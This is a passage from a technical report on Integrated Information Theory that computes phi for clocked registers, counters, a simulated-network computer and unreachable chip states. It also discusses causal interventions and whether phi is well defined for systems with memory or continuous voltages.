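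Adding the clock to the candidate system still gives a φs of zero. The clock acts on A and B, but neither acts on the clock, so cutting the connections from the registers to the clock changes nothing. Each register alone also has a φs of zero. The only complex in the circuit is the clock alone, which has a φs of 1 ibit because it is a single unit whose next state depends on its present one. These figures come from the 2023 formulas; under the 2025 revision they are all zero, because the circuit is deterministic.

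### Slower clocks and longer updates

Suppose an outside counter keeps the clock high for ten steps and then low for ten. The counter's present state determines whether the clock was high or low one step ago, so the clock's past state is again certain. When the clock has just gone high, the registers kept their values on the previous step, and φs is zero. At each of the next nine steps, the registers have just swapped values and are about to swap again, so φs is 2 ibits. φs is zero throughout the low phase. The pair is therefore a complex for 9 steps out of every 20.

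The counter matters even though it has no direct connection to A or B. A modeller who leaves it out might describe the clock as flipping at random in 10% of steps. With both registers on, φs would then be 1.46 ibits at every step of the high phase, including the first.

An engineer would instead use registers that respond only when the clock rises, because repeated swapping within one cycle would make the result depend on exactly how long the clock stayed high. The pair then swaps once per cycle and holds at all remaining steps. Every swap has a hold before and after it, so at this grain φs is zero at all times, however long the cycle lasts.

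The result changes again if several steps count as one update. Return to the first circuit, where the clock flips at every step. Any two steps in a row contain one swap and one hold, in some order, so the pair swaps over every two-step update whatever the clock's phase. Both sides now show a swap, and φs is 2 ibits. Other lengths give other answers, because two swaps cancel out:

| Steps per update | Swaps if the clock starts high | Swaps if the clock starts low | φs |
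|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

These values depend on the clock continuing to run during an update. If the clock were instead held in its present state throughout a two-step update, the registers would swap twice or not at all, and φs would return to zero.

IIT has a rule for choosing the length of an update. Albantakis and colleagues take the grain with the highest φs, just as they do when choosing between candidate systems, though coarser units must also meet conditions of their own. If A and B meet those conditions, the rule selects the two-step description. A calculation for an ordinary clocked circuit can therefore give zero at the level of gate delays but a nonzero value at the level of clock cycles.

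### A tollbooth with and without feedback

Most published examples start directly from the clock cycle. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, designed two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Each circuit stores the count in three JK flip-flops, a common register with two inputs, J and K. When the clock ticks, a flip-flop keeps its value if both inputs are off, flips if both are on, switches on if only J is on, and switches off if only K is on.

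Three bits have eight joint states, one for each count from zero to seven. The circuits differ only in which state stands for which count:

| Quarters received | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

This table contains both transition matrices in full. In the matrix with feedback, for example, the row for 110 has a 1 in the column for 010 and zeros everywhere else. Each quarter moves the circuit down one line, and the eighth returns it to 000, which lifts the barrier.

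Hanson and Walker assigned the first set of labels at random and chose the second so that influence runs one way. In the first circuit, the first flip-flop's next value depends on all three flip-flops. In the second circuit, the first flip-flop flips at every quarter, regardless of the other two. The second flips when the first is on, and the third flips when the first two are both on. PyPhi gave a Φ above zero in every state of the first circuit and zero in every state of the second.

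A single cut shows where the difference comes from (the calculation is made up for this report and uses the 2023 formulas). Both circuits are in state 000, and the cut replaces the signals from the second and third flip-flops to the first with noise. In the circuit without feedback, this changes nothing, so the loss is zero and φs must be zero. In the circuit with feedback, the first flip-flop's chance of turning on falls from 1 to 0.75, a loss of log2(1 / 0.75), or 0.42 ibits. The loss on the cause side is the same.

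Hanson and Walker also claim that engineers could rebuild either circuit from different gates without affecting Φ, as long as the flip-flops followed the same rules. That is true if the flip-flops are the units and an update is one clock cycle. But IIT also considers the gates as candidate units, and at that level the choice of gates can matter. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) analyzes a circuit of 55 NOR gates, which come on only when all their inputs are off. The same circuit can also be described as 20 AND and OR units that update every two gate steps. Φ has one local peak at the level of the NOR gates, where it is 0.453, and another at a level of AND and OR units. Rebuilding the circuit from other gates would keep the description in AND and OR units but replace the one in NOR gates.

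### A computer that simulates four gates

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2025) is the most detailed application of IIT to a computer. It starts from the gates and compares a small network with a computer that simulates it. The network has four deterministic on-off units, P, Q, R and S, connected in loops. All four form one complex with a Φ of 391.25 ibits. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, repeats this figure.

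The computer is a stored-program machine, meaning that it works through instructions held in its own memory as patterns of bits. It has 117 on-off units, and Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe what they do:

| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| Data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′ | Hold the simulated state of the four-unit network |
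| Program and instruction registers | Hold the network's transition probability matrix |
| Multiplexer | Uses the simulated state to select the next state from the stored matrix |
| Buffer units | Keep the next state until the data registers are due to change |
| Clock and frequency dividers | Determine when the data registers change |

The computer therefore stores one transition matrix as data, and its own transition matrix is far larger. In state-by-node form, the stored matrix for four deterministic units needs only 16 × 4 = 64 one-bit entries.

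The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the network. Its data registers don't change during those updates, and afterwards they hold the network's next state. The two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

The clock and the stored program are among the 117 units, so an analysis of the whole computer has no background units. The whole computer has a φs of zero. It instead divides into 24 small complexes, each with few distinctions and relations and a Φ of at most 6 ibits. Marshall and colleagues report that this result holds across the computer's states.

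They attribute the fragmentation mainly to bottlenecks, such as a shared pathway that nearly all influence has to pass through. But a bottleneck can leave a small positive φs, and the value for the whole system is exactly zero. The register pair suggests a simpler reason for the zero. If the clock drives the other units and receives nothing from them, cutting all the connections into the clock changes nothing. A stored program that the machine never rewrites would have the same effect.

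Findlay and colleagues then changed the simulated network to four units, W, X, Y and Z, that follow Rule 110, in which each cell in a row updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The new network has a very different cause-effect structure from the old one, but the computer's small complexes hardly change. A new program changes the bits in memory but not the wiring, so the computer's 117-unit matrix stays the same and only the present state used in the calculation differs.

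The comparison predates the 2025 revision. Under that revision, the deterministic four-unit network isn't a complex either, so strictly the contrast disappears unless the network has a little noise. Marshall and colleagues adopt the revision in their account of the theory but still report the old comparison.

### Whether a coarser description restores the network

The eight-update delay raises the same issue as the two-step update of the register pair. Suppose we observe the four data registers only once every eight updates, always at the same point in the clock's cycle, and leave the program unchanged. If we set the registers to any of their 16 states, eight updates should take them to the state that the original network would have reached in one update. At this grain, the registers have the same transition probability matrix as the network, so the 2023 formulas would give the same Φ of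 391.25 ibits.

According to Marshall and colleagues, coarser descriptions of the computer still fail to reproduce the network's cause-effect structure, because the groups of gates that IIT accepts as units don't match the parts that matter for the simulation, and because the bottlenecks rule out a complex with a high Φ. For example, P′ influences Q′ only through gates in the multiplexer that also carry the influence of R′ and S′. If those gates belong to P′, they can't also belong to the other three, and if they belong to none of the four, the registers no longer act on one another directly.

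The matrix alone, with its four units and 16 states, cannot distinguish the original network from the data registers of its simulator. IIT distinguishes them by its rules about units, under which the registers do not qualify as units of a system at that grain. The conclusion about computers therefore depends on those rules, which a later section examines.

### Processors with billions of transistors

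Marshall and colleagues argue that their result isn't limited to 117 units, because the design can be extended to any size to simulate any target to any precision, and the features that fragment it remain. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) likewise predicts that a physical computer will break down into many parts whatever software it runs. Neither work calculates φs for a commercial processor.

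The register pair supports part of this conclusion. Suppose an error-free chip has an outside clock, its registers respond only when the clock rises, and each update is one gate delay. On any step without a rise, a register's next value depends only on its present value, so cutting its inputs loses nothing. Rises never occur on two steps in a row, so for any candidate system that contains a register and at least one other unit, at least one of the cause and effect sides is zero at every moment.

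The remaining sets contain only gates. Designers normally avoid loops in the gates between registers, so at least one gate in any such set receives no input from the others, and φs is again zero. The only complexes at this grain are single registers and perhaps parts of the clock, regardless of the chip's size. If one models the registers as gates wired in loops, each register may form a slightly larger complex.

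This argument has gaps that matter for real processors. In many chips, the chip's own logic switches off the clock to idle parts to save power, so the timing is no longer purely an outside influence. More importantly, the argument does not cover updates that span one clock cycle, over which registers can influence one another in loops.

Memory limits φs even at that coarser grain. In an idealised example, the candidate system consists of 2³⁰ memory cells (about a billion) and registers that hold an address, a bit to be written and an instruction to write it or not. At any moment, nearly every cell is keeping its value. If noise replaces everything that enters one such cell, the random address, instruction and bit change its value in only one case in 2³², so the loss is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ ibits.

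IIT defines the weakest partition as the one with the least loss per possible connection severed, so φs can exceed the loss from this cut. But the cut severs N − 1 possible connections in a system of N units, and no partition severs more than N × (N − 1). The weakest partition's total loss, φs, is therefore at most N times the loss from this cut, or about 0.36 ibits. A billion cells and their control registers together have a lower φs than the two registers that swap.

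A smaller set of registers inside the processor could still score higher, and nothing about logic gates prevents this. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proves that certain rings of deterministic on-off units have a Φ that grows without limit under IIT 4.0. Each unit in the ring takes the exclusive-or of its own state and those of its two clockwise neighbours. The ring must have at least eight units, and the number must not be a multiple of three. Such a ring is a complex in every state and against every background. A ring of 20 units has a Φ above 2.6 × 10⁷ ibits, and a ring of 40 has one above 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. The computer proof checker Lean verified every step.

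An engineering student could build the ring of 40 on an ordinary programmable chip, with 40 registers and 80 two-input XOR gates. If one clock cycle is one update, the registers have exactly Mayeux's matrix. If one gate delay is one update, then by the argument above, every set that includes a register and another unit has a φs of zero. A register and its gates might still count together as one coarser unit, because each register in the ring can have two XOR gates of its own. In Findlay's computer, the data registers share a multiplexer, which prevents this. If the ring's coarser units also meet IIT's other conditions, a cheap chip would have had an enormous Φ under the 2023 formulas. Under the revised ones, its φs would depend on its gates' error rate.

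IIT therefore doesn't rule out consciousness in all digital systems. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to conventional computers that fetch and execute instructions, and leave open whether other designs, such as chips wired more like brains, could be conscious. The processors that run large AI models fall between these cases, since they have clocks and shared memory but also thousands of arithmetic circuits working in parallel. The analysis of the 117-unit machine doesn't determine φs for these processors' registers.

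### The functionalist reply

Findlay and colleagues contrast their result with computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the two systems match only in their behaviour. The network's units act on one another directly, while the computer looks up each next state in a stored table, so the two run different algorithms. Functionalists who think consciousness depends on the algorithm can agree that the two systems might differ in consciousness.

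A simulation that reproduces every neuron and synapse of a brain is a harder case, because it copies the functional roles inside the brain as well as the behaviour. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, still deny that such a simulation would be conscious. They compare it to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. A functionalist will answer that some properties do carry over to a simulation, since a simulated calculator really adds. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like addition or more like gravity.

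Hanson and Walker object that the two tollbooths differ in Φ but would give identical signs of the kind researchers use to test IIT's predictions, such as wakefulness and what people report. If behaviour is the test of consciousness, IIT is wrong about at least one of the tollbooths. Otherwise, it is unclear what observation could count against the theory.

Marshall and colleagues reply that researchers should test the theory on healthy adult humans, who are clearly conscious, and then extend it to machines. They also suggest that evolution has kept function and experience together in humans. Scientists often extend tested theories to cases they can't observe directly, but doing so here works only if the human evidence supports IIT's structure over other features that human brains share. The evidence would also have to support IIT's choice of units, since Findlay's data registers and the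 original network have the same matrix at a coarser grain.

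## States that the hardware never enters or cannot be put into

With one program loaded, the 117-unit computer cycles through only about 128 joint states (16 simulated states times eight clock phases) out of roughly 10³⁵. The other rows of its matrix describe transitions from states it never enters, yet the formulas weight all rows equally. This equal weighting matters less if the transition probabilities in each unused row are well defined, which depends on why the hardware never enters that state.

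### Two pairs that both stay off

In an example made up for this report, two machines each have two units, A and B, and all the units are off. In the first machine, each unit copies the other at every update. In the second, both units are off after every update, whatever state someone puts them in. Left alone, both machines stay off forever.

| State now | Next, copying pair | Next, stuck pair |
|---|---|---|
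| Both off | Both off | Both off |
| Only A on | Only B on | Both off |
| Only B on | Only A on | Both off |
| Both on | Both on | Both off |

Under the 2023 formulas, the copying pair and the stuck pair differ in φs only because of three rows that neither pair uses. The copying pair has a φs of 2 ibits. Its average chance of "both off" over all four rows is 1/4, and cutting either connection halves the chance that the pair stays off. For the stuck pair, the average is 1 and no cut changes anything, so φs is zero.

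The 2025 revision gives both pairs zero, because both are deterministic. If each unit errs in 20% of updates, the copying pair gets 0.64 ibits and the stuck pair still gets zero. Noisy pairs visit all four states, so one could tell them apart from a long recording. In good hardware that would take far too long, because if gates err independently once in 10¹² updates, ten particular gates err together once in 10¹²⁰.

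Dependence on unused rows is not strange in itself. A fuse that never blows still protects a circuit, because it would blow if the current rose. Mayner and colleagues add, in their paper on PyPhi, that equal weights isolate what happens across a single update from the influence of earlier states. But the comparison with a fuse works only if there is a fact about what the hardware would do from each unused state.

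### Rows that a chip designer can fill in freely

Engineers often have no reason to care about these rows. Logic synthesis software turns a description of what a chip should do into a network of gates. If the chip never enters some state in normal use, the software can treat that state as a "don't care", meaning that any next state is acceptable, and choose one that makes the circuit smaller or easier to test.

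Suppose registers A and B cycle through three states in order: both off, only A on, and only B on. They never enter "both on", so a designer can choose any state to follow it. The circuit is invented for this report, and the φs values below come from applying the 2023 formulas to it, with one clock cycle per update.

| After "both on" comes | A comes on if | B comes on if | φs when both are off | φs when only A is on | φs when only B is on |
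|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B on | Both were off | A was on | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on | A and B matched | A was on | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both off | Both were off | Only A was on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A on | A and B matched | Only A was on | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four circuits count correctly, but their φs values differ because the unused row determines how much each register depends on the other. For example, in the state "only A on", the effect of cutting B's connection to A depends on A's rule. If A comes on only after both registers were off, it is certain to go off next regardless of B's state, so the cut loses no information. If A comes on whenever the two registers matched, B's state determines whether A is on next, and the cut loses 1 ibit.

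According to the 2023 version of IIT, the choice between these circuits determines whether the two registers ever form a conscious system. A designer would make that choice for engineering reasons. The first circuit needs the least logic, a single gate and a wire. In the second, a stray error that turned both registers on would leave them stuck on.

*Synthesis for random testability using unreachable states in integrated circuits* (Kravets, Kusko et al., 2019), an IBM patent, describes a way to make chips easier to test by changing what they do in states that normal execution never reaches. According to the patent, most chip designs have such states. The software finds them and adds gates that act only there. It adds an OR gate where a signal is too rarely on and an AND gate where it is too rarely off, which helps random test patterns expose defects. In normal use the added logic stays inactive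 and the chip behaves as before. At the grain of one clock cycle, the chip's transition probability matrix changes only in the rows for unreachable states, but that can be enough to change φs.

A manufacturing defect can have the same effect. Schat, in *On the Relationship between Stuck-At Fault Coverage and Transition fault Coverage*, calls faults "irrelevant" if they appear only in states the chip can't reach in use. These faults matter for Φ, because two chips from one production line could run every program identically and still differ in φs if one had such a defect.

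Φ is defined for each of these chips, because each finished counter has one definite row for "both on", which an experimenter could find. But in this example, Φ can't be calculated from a chip's specification or from a complete record of its normal operation.

### Loading any state through a scan chain

Chip testers already perform the experiment that defines the transition probability matrix. They use standard equipment called a scan chain, which Kravets and colleagues describe. A signal called scan enable links all the chip's flip-flops into one line, and each clock cycle shifts every bit one place along it. The tester feeds in any pattern through a single pin, switches scan enable off, lets the chip run for one ordinary cycle, and then shifts the result out.

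These patterns include states that the chip never enters in use. *On the Generation of Scan-Based Test Sets with Reachable States* (Pomeranz, 2004) looks for such states in s27, a small benchmark circuit with four inputs and three registers. The test set for s27 had six patterns, one of which loaded the register state 110. A simulated search found input sequences leading to every other register state in the test set, but the search for 110 passed through six different states in 20 steps without finding it.

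The search was not exhaustive, but the circuit's standard wiring explains why it failed. The gate that computes the second register's next value also feeds the NOR gate that computes the first register's next value, so the two registers can never come on together. The row for 110 is still definite. If the four inputs are 0100, the gates give 001 as the next state, which a tester could check by loading 110.

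Pomeranz wants tests to avoid such states because a test that starts from one may reject a chip for a fault that could never affect its owner. The test may also make the chip use more power than it was designed for, which can damage it. In s27, Pomeranz's procedure replaced the test that loads 110 with one that loads 100. Pomeranz and Reddy (2009), in *Definition and generation of partially-functional broadside tests*, take a less strict approach, using "partially-reachable" states to catch more faults while keeping switching activity close to normal.

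For registers, experimenters can therefore measure transition probabilities even for states well outside normal operation. However, *On generating pseudo-functional delay fault tests for scan designs* (2005) warns that loading unused states can increase the demand for supply current. If the voltage sags as a result, the tester may record the chip's low-voltage behavior in the matrix row for normal voltage.

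A scan chain also sets only the registers. The registers and inputs then determine the values of the gates between them. If the gates are the units, as they are when an update lasts one gate delay, the tester cannot set most combinations of their states.

### Present states that nothing leads to

The word "unreachable" means different things in chip testing and in IIT. Pomeranz draws a circuit with a state S1 that can follow itself but that no other state leads to. A tester calls S1 unreachable because the chip never enters it in use. PyPhi checks only whether the matrix allows a state to be reached, and S1 passes because it is its own predecessor. A state with no predecessor, not even itself, fails, and PyPhi's *exceptions* page lists a separate error for this case.

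Suppose that units A and B will each be on at the next step only if both are on now, and that only A is currently on. (This example and its variants below are made up for this report.) "Both on" leads to itself and the other three states lead to "both off", so no state leads to "only A on". The pair is certain to go to "both off" next, so its effect information is log2 (1 / 0.75), or 0.42 ibits. But the cause formula divides zero by zero because no previous state could have produced the present one. The same thing happened for the AND pair with a flipping background unit. The problem there came from fixing the background, but this pair has no background.

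When a real circuit powers on, it can start in a state that its logic never produces, because each flip-flop settles into whichever value small differences between its transistors favour. Designers can deal with this by using a hardware reset or a "synchronising sequence" of inputs. *Reset and partial-reset-based functional broadside tests* (2012) contrasts the two because the starting point affects which states count as reachable.

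One could set φs to zero when a state has no predecessor, since IIT requires a system to have a cause within itself as well as an effect. This is harmless for the pair above, because B is off and will stay off whatever A does, so cutting A's connection to B loses nothing on the effect side. The decision is substantial if B instead copies A. "Only A on" still has no predecessor, because A can come on only after both were on, and then B would be on too. But the next state is now "only B on", and the effect side of φs is 2 ibits, which setting φs to zero would disregard.

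Adding a little noise gives every state a predecessor, so the formulas return a number, but that number depends on the kind of noise. If every error is equally likely, φs is zero for the variant in which B copies A. If the error of A turning on after "both off" is ten times as likely as any other error, φs is about 0.72 ibits by the 2023 formulas. Both figures hold however rare the errors are, so φs would depend on the ratio between error rates that might all be too small to measure. Under the 2025 revision, φs is close to zero in both cases because the next state is almost certain.

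A better answer is that the model is incomplete. If the hardware is in a state, something put it there, such as a reset line, the power supply or a scan chain. Suppose a reset line forces the pair into "only A on" and has just switched off. If the model includes the line as a background unit, the 2023 rule implies that the line was on one update ago. The pair would then have entered its present state whatever its previous state was, so the cause information and φs are both zero. In a complete model, a state with no predecessor never occurs, so it needs no value of Φ.

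That disposes of the zero in the denominator, but not of the row, which still enters the averages for the states that do occur.

### Whether an intervention has to be possible

The matrix contains p(x | do(u)) for every state u, so the values in the unused rows depend on what do(u) means. In Pearl's account, a mechanism determines each variable from its direct causes. Setting a variable to x means replacing its mechanism with the fixed value x and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. James Woodward points out in *Causation and Manipulability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that this definition does not require that any process be able to carry out the change.

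Woodward's own account describes the process, I, that changes X in order to find out whether X affects Y. It has four conditions:

- I alone determines the value of X.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were.

Loading a pattern through a scan chain can break the second condition, just as giving patients a drug does if they recover because they expect to and not because of the drug. The pattern is supposed to be the only thing that affects the next state, but loading it may also affect that state by pulling down the supply voltage. A tester can reduce the problem by letting the voltage recover before the ordinary cycle.

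Woodward requires only that an intervention meeting these conditions be coherent and that a well-supported theory determine its result. No person or physical process has to be able to carry it out. For example, the Moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything massive enough to move the Moon might disturb the tides directly. Newton's theory still determines what the tides would do if only the Moon's pull changed.

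Pearl is more permissive. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) responds to epidemiologists who argue that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because diet and exercise can produce the same weight but different death rates. He says that do(x) refers to a minimal change, as if "Lady Nature" set the variable without touching anything that people would have to change in order to set it. For example, nobody can alter the pressure of a gas without altering its volume, temperature or amount, but it still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects a ride.

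Both accounts answer the simple objection that nobody could put a chip into a certain state, but neither shows that the chip's matrix has a row for that state. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, writes that the effect of setting X is well-defined when X is part of a causal model, because one can calculate it from the model. However, Pearl's operator takes the model as given, while IIT requires the hardware itself to determine which model is correct.

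Pearl proposes checking such a model indirectly by testing its other implications, and compares this to finding Neptune through its pull on Uranus. He also shows that whether the effects of untried actions can be inferred from tried ones depends on the causal structure. In one of his causal diagrams, experiments on a variable Z are enough to calculate the effect of setting X, which nobody has set, while in another the effect can be found only by setting X itself. Whether a circuit's tested rows determine its untested rows also depends on how the circuit works.

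The stricter notion of intervention fits IIT's commitments better. Albantakis and colleagues define physical existence operationally, by what one can observe and manipulate, and ask for evidence that a unit reliably takes and makes a difference. A row that depends on a change nothing could bring about doesn't fit that definition well. IIT's proponents can fill in more rows by adopting Pearl's notion, but they then rely on a model instead of the manipulation their definition calls for.

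*What Does 'Information' Mean in Integrated Information Theory?* (2018) responds to the objection that testing a system from outside makes its causal power extrinsic. It argues that an outside intervention is only a tool for revealing causal links within the system. That seems right, provided the intervention leaves those links intact.

Taking the word "universe" in IIT literally raises a further difficulty. Pearl writes that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim controversial. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger, for example, objects that one can imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws of nature to work out what follows. This difficulty doesn't arise for a chip on a test bench, because the bench is outside the model.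 But the more complete the description becomes, the more IIT has to rely on imagining the system in a different state, as Reutlinger suggests.

### Filling the missing rows from the parts

The best argument that the matrix exists anyway is that the gates' local tables determine every row, even for combinations nobody has tried. The 110 row of s27 comes from this reasoning, and a tester with a scan chain could confirm that row.

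The argument holds only if each part's mechanism still works under the intervention. This condition can fail when two drivers, the output stages that pull a wire's voltage up or down, share a wire. In normal use at most one driver is active. If both are active and pull in opposite directions, current flows through them directly from the supply to ground. The wire settles at some voltage in between, and the drivers may burn out. The drivers' tables contradict each other, since one gives "high" for the wire and the other gives "low". Circuit simulators typically mark such a wire with an X, for unknown.

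The effect on φs can be large even when the circuit is nowhere near this conflict. Suppose that in the three-step counter, A's driver pulls a shared wire high and B's driver pulls it low, with a weak resistor keeping it low when neither is active. B takes its next value from the wire, and A comes on next if both registers were off. The circuit counts correctly, and the drivers would conflict only if both registers were on. By the 2023 formulas, φs when both registers are off is:

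| What would happen in the conflict | State after "both on" | φs with both registers off |
|---|---|---|
| A's driver would win | Only B on | 2 |
| B's driver would win | Both off | 0 |
| Either could win, with equal probability | Only B on or both off | 0.28 |

A defender of IIT can reply that physics determines which driver would override the other, even if the local tables do not. Following Pearl's idea of a minimal change, one imagines turning both registers on while the temperature, the supply voltage and the condition of the transistors stay as they are. The laws of electricity then give a probability for what B would store one clock cycle later. Burning out takes longer than that, so damage is mainly a problem for running 1,000 trials on the same chip.

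This reply is good, but it means that local logic is not enough to determine the row. The row also depends on the relative strength of two transistors, which differs between chips, and on the temperature, which changes from hour to hour. Of two counters with the same wiring, one could have a φs of 2 and the other a φs of zero because of a slight difference in transistor width, although neither will ever enter the state in which the width matters.

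Hardware cannot be put into combinations of states that physics excludes. If a modeller treats a volatile register and its power supply as two on-off units, the transition probability matrix needs a row for "register on, power off", even though the register stores nothing without power. Voltage, current and resistance in one component give a similar case. Ohm's law fixes each of them given the other two, so a model that treats them as three separate units would have rows for combinations that cannot exist.

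*Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* discusses the condition that these models violate, which Woodward calls "independent fixability". The condition requires that one can set each variable to any of its possible values, whatever values the others have. Causes and their effects satisfy it, but a thing and its constituents do not. IIT has a matching requirement, since Albantakis and colleagues assume that one can observe and manipulate units independently. The excluded row is therefore a sign that the modeller chose the wrong units.

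Choosing better units removes the impossible state's row and also changes the result. The modeller can treat the register and its power supply as one unit with three states: unpowered, storing "off" and storing "on". Suppose the supply stays as it is and the register keeps its bit while powered. The effect information from "storing on" is then log2 3, or 1.58 ibits. With two units and four rows, it would be 2 ibits if the modeller filled the impossible row with "register off, power off". The impossible state raises the value because the calculation counts it as another possibility for the hardware.

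Individual gates are a more favourable case than shared wires. An experimenter has to overpower a gate with a probe to hold its output high when its inputs would make it low. A cosmic-ray particle can briefly do much the same by depositing charge in a transistor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a natural process of this kind can count as an intervention if it has the right causal history. If the disturbance is brief and stays in one place, the gates downstream respond according to their tables.

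| Hardware and units | Can someone set every combination? | Do the other mechanisms survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Registers on a chip with a full scan chain | Yes | Yes, within the chip's voltage and temperature limits |
| Gates on the same chip | Only by overriding them | Usually, if the override is brief and local |
| Registers that control a shared wire | Yes, though some combinations risk damage | Not when two drivers conflict |
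| A register and its own power supply | No | The impossible rows have no contents |

The limits in the first row of this table become stricter as parts get smaller and closer together. In dense memory chips, repeatedly accessing one row of cells can flip bits in adjacent rows, so a cell's behaviour depends on neighbours it isn't wired to. *Classical and Quantum Causal Interventions* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2018) treats interventions as physical operations and shows that the thermodynamics of measurement and feedback constrains them. Setting a register to a chosen value must release a little heat, which is negligible for a component of billions of atoms but may not be for a unit of a few atoms.

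Brains have no scan chain, and their parts are much less insulated from one another than a chip's. Forcing a large group of neurons to fire changes the concentration of ions in the surrounding fluid, which changes how readily neighbouring neurons fire. So a table measured for one neuron while the rest of the tissue is quiet may be wrong for most of the rows that the theory averages over. This is a problem for IIT because its proponents want to test the theory on human brains before applying it to machines.

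## Memory, continuous voltages and the choice of grain

Every matrix so far has described on-off units whose present states determine the probabilities of their next states. In real hardware, voltages vary continuously, and the behavior of some parts also depends on what happened to them earlier. Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that Φ has no definite value for many such physical systems.

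### Equal weights, memory and grain

The equal weights in IIT's formulas work if there are finitely many possible states, or if the states fill a range with definite ends. They fail for a variable that could be any whole number, because the weights must add up to one, and infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. Barrett and Mediano's example of a variable without definite ends is the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which has no precise upper or lower limit.

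The formulas also need a single probability for each next state given the present one. A description has memory (is non-Markovian) if earlier states help predict the next state even when the present state is known. The probability then depends on which histories could have led to the present state and how likely each one is, and the formulas don't specify this.

IIT's rule of taking the grain with the highest φs makes the problem worse. Albantakis and colleagues say that the search should in principle cover every possible grain, from brain regions down to quarks and from minutes down to microseconds. One can't pick the highest of a set of values if one is undefined. Barrett and Mediano conclude that a single grain with memory leaves Φ undefined for the whole system. They cite evidence of memory in EEG recordings and in the currents through channels in cell membranes. Barrett and colleagues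 repeat the argument for IIT 4.0 and conclude that the theory's algorithm gives no output for brains.

A defender of IIT could exclude grains with memory from the search, but this would probably rule out neurons and groups of neurons, which are among the units that IIT's proponents consider most plausible for human consciousness. Lumping fine parts together usually creates memory, because the lumped state omits details that earlier states would help to infer.

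Barrett and Mediano's remaining complaint applies only to IIT 3.0, which compared probability distributions by how far probability would have to move between states to turn one distribution into the other. This requires a distance between states, which can reasonably be defined in several ways for units with more than two states. IIT 4.0 needs no such distance because it compares two probabilities of the same state, using the p × log2(p / q) formula from the first section.

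### A random walk with a threshold

Barrett and Mediano illustrate the problem with a number S that goes up or down by one at each update, with equal probability. A unit X is on when S is above a threshold, here zero, and off otherwise.

X has memory because the time since it came on gives information about S. When X has just come on, S must be 1, so X has a 50% chance of going off at the next update. If X stays on, S must have risen to 2, so X can't go off at the update after that. Counting the possible walks gives these probabilities, calculated for this report:

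| Updates since X came on | Chance that X is still on at the next update |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

A matrix for X has only one entry for going from "on" to "on". Calculating it would require averaging over every position of S above zero, weighted by the probability of each. But S has no upper limit, and the range of positions it could have reached keeps growing with the length of the walk. Barrett and Mediano conclude that the entry is undefined.

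One could give equal weight to the lowest N positions above zero and let N grow. X can go off only from S = 1, and does so half the time, so it stays on with probability 1 − 1/(2N). This probability is 0.95 for ten positions and 0.9995 for a thousand, and approaches 1 as N grows. A matrix with that limit as its entry would describe a unit that never changes, with a φs of 1 ibit under the 2023 formulas. But the real X is certain to change eventually, because a walk of this kind always returns to zero.

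A computer running this walk would have to store S in a finite register. Suppose it uses an eight-bit counter that wraps around from 255 to 0, and X is the counter's highest bit. Because there are now only 256 states, equal weights exist, and they give X a 127/128 probability of staying on. Finite hardware solves the problem of infinitely many states, but X still has memory, since its chance of changing depends on how long ago it last changed.

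### Voltages

A wire in a chip that runs at 1 volt normally stays between 0 and 1 volt. These limits are not exact, because fast signals overshoot them and the random motion of electrons adds noise with no sharp maximum. If a modeller treats them as exact anyway, the modeller can give all values in the range equal weight, but the resulting distribution depends on which quantity the modeller uses.

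In an example made up for this report, a wire counts as "high" above 0.5 volts and always keeps its value. If every voltage is equally likely, the wire is high half the time, and being high has 1 ibit of effect information. The energy stored on the wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so if every energy is equally likely instead, the wire is high three quarters of the time. The effect information is then log2 (1 / 0.75), or 0.42 ibits.

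*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* replies to Barrett and Mediano that every relevant classical system has a standard uniform measure, such as ordinary length for a variable on a line. This measure is enough to define an average, even for some unbounded variables. But length along the voltage axis gives different weights from length along the energy axis, so the choice of axis still needs justification.

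The alternative is to divide the voltage into intervals and treat each as a state. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has shown IIT's quantities stay bounded as the number of intervals grows. If a wire kept its voltage perfectly, its effect information would grow without bound, from 1 ibit with two intervals to 10 ibits with 1,024.

Noise can prevent this. Suppose that at each update the voltage moves to a random point within the same sixteenth of the range. (This example is also made up for this report.)

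| Number of intervals | Chance of the likeliest next interval | Effect information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 ibit |
| 16 | 1 | 4 ibits |
| 64 | 1/4 | 1 ibit |
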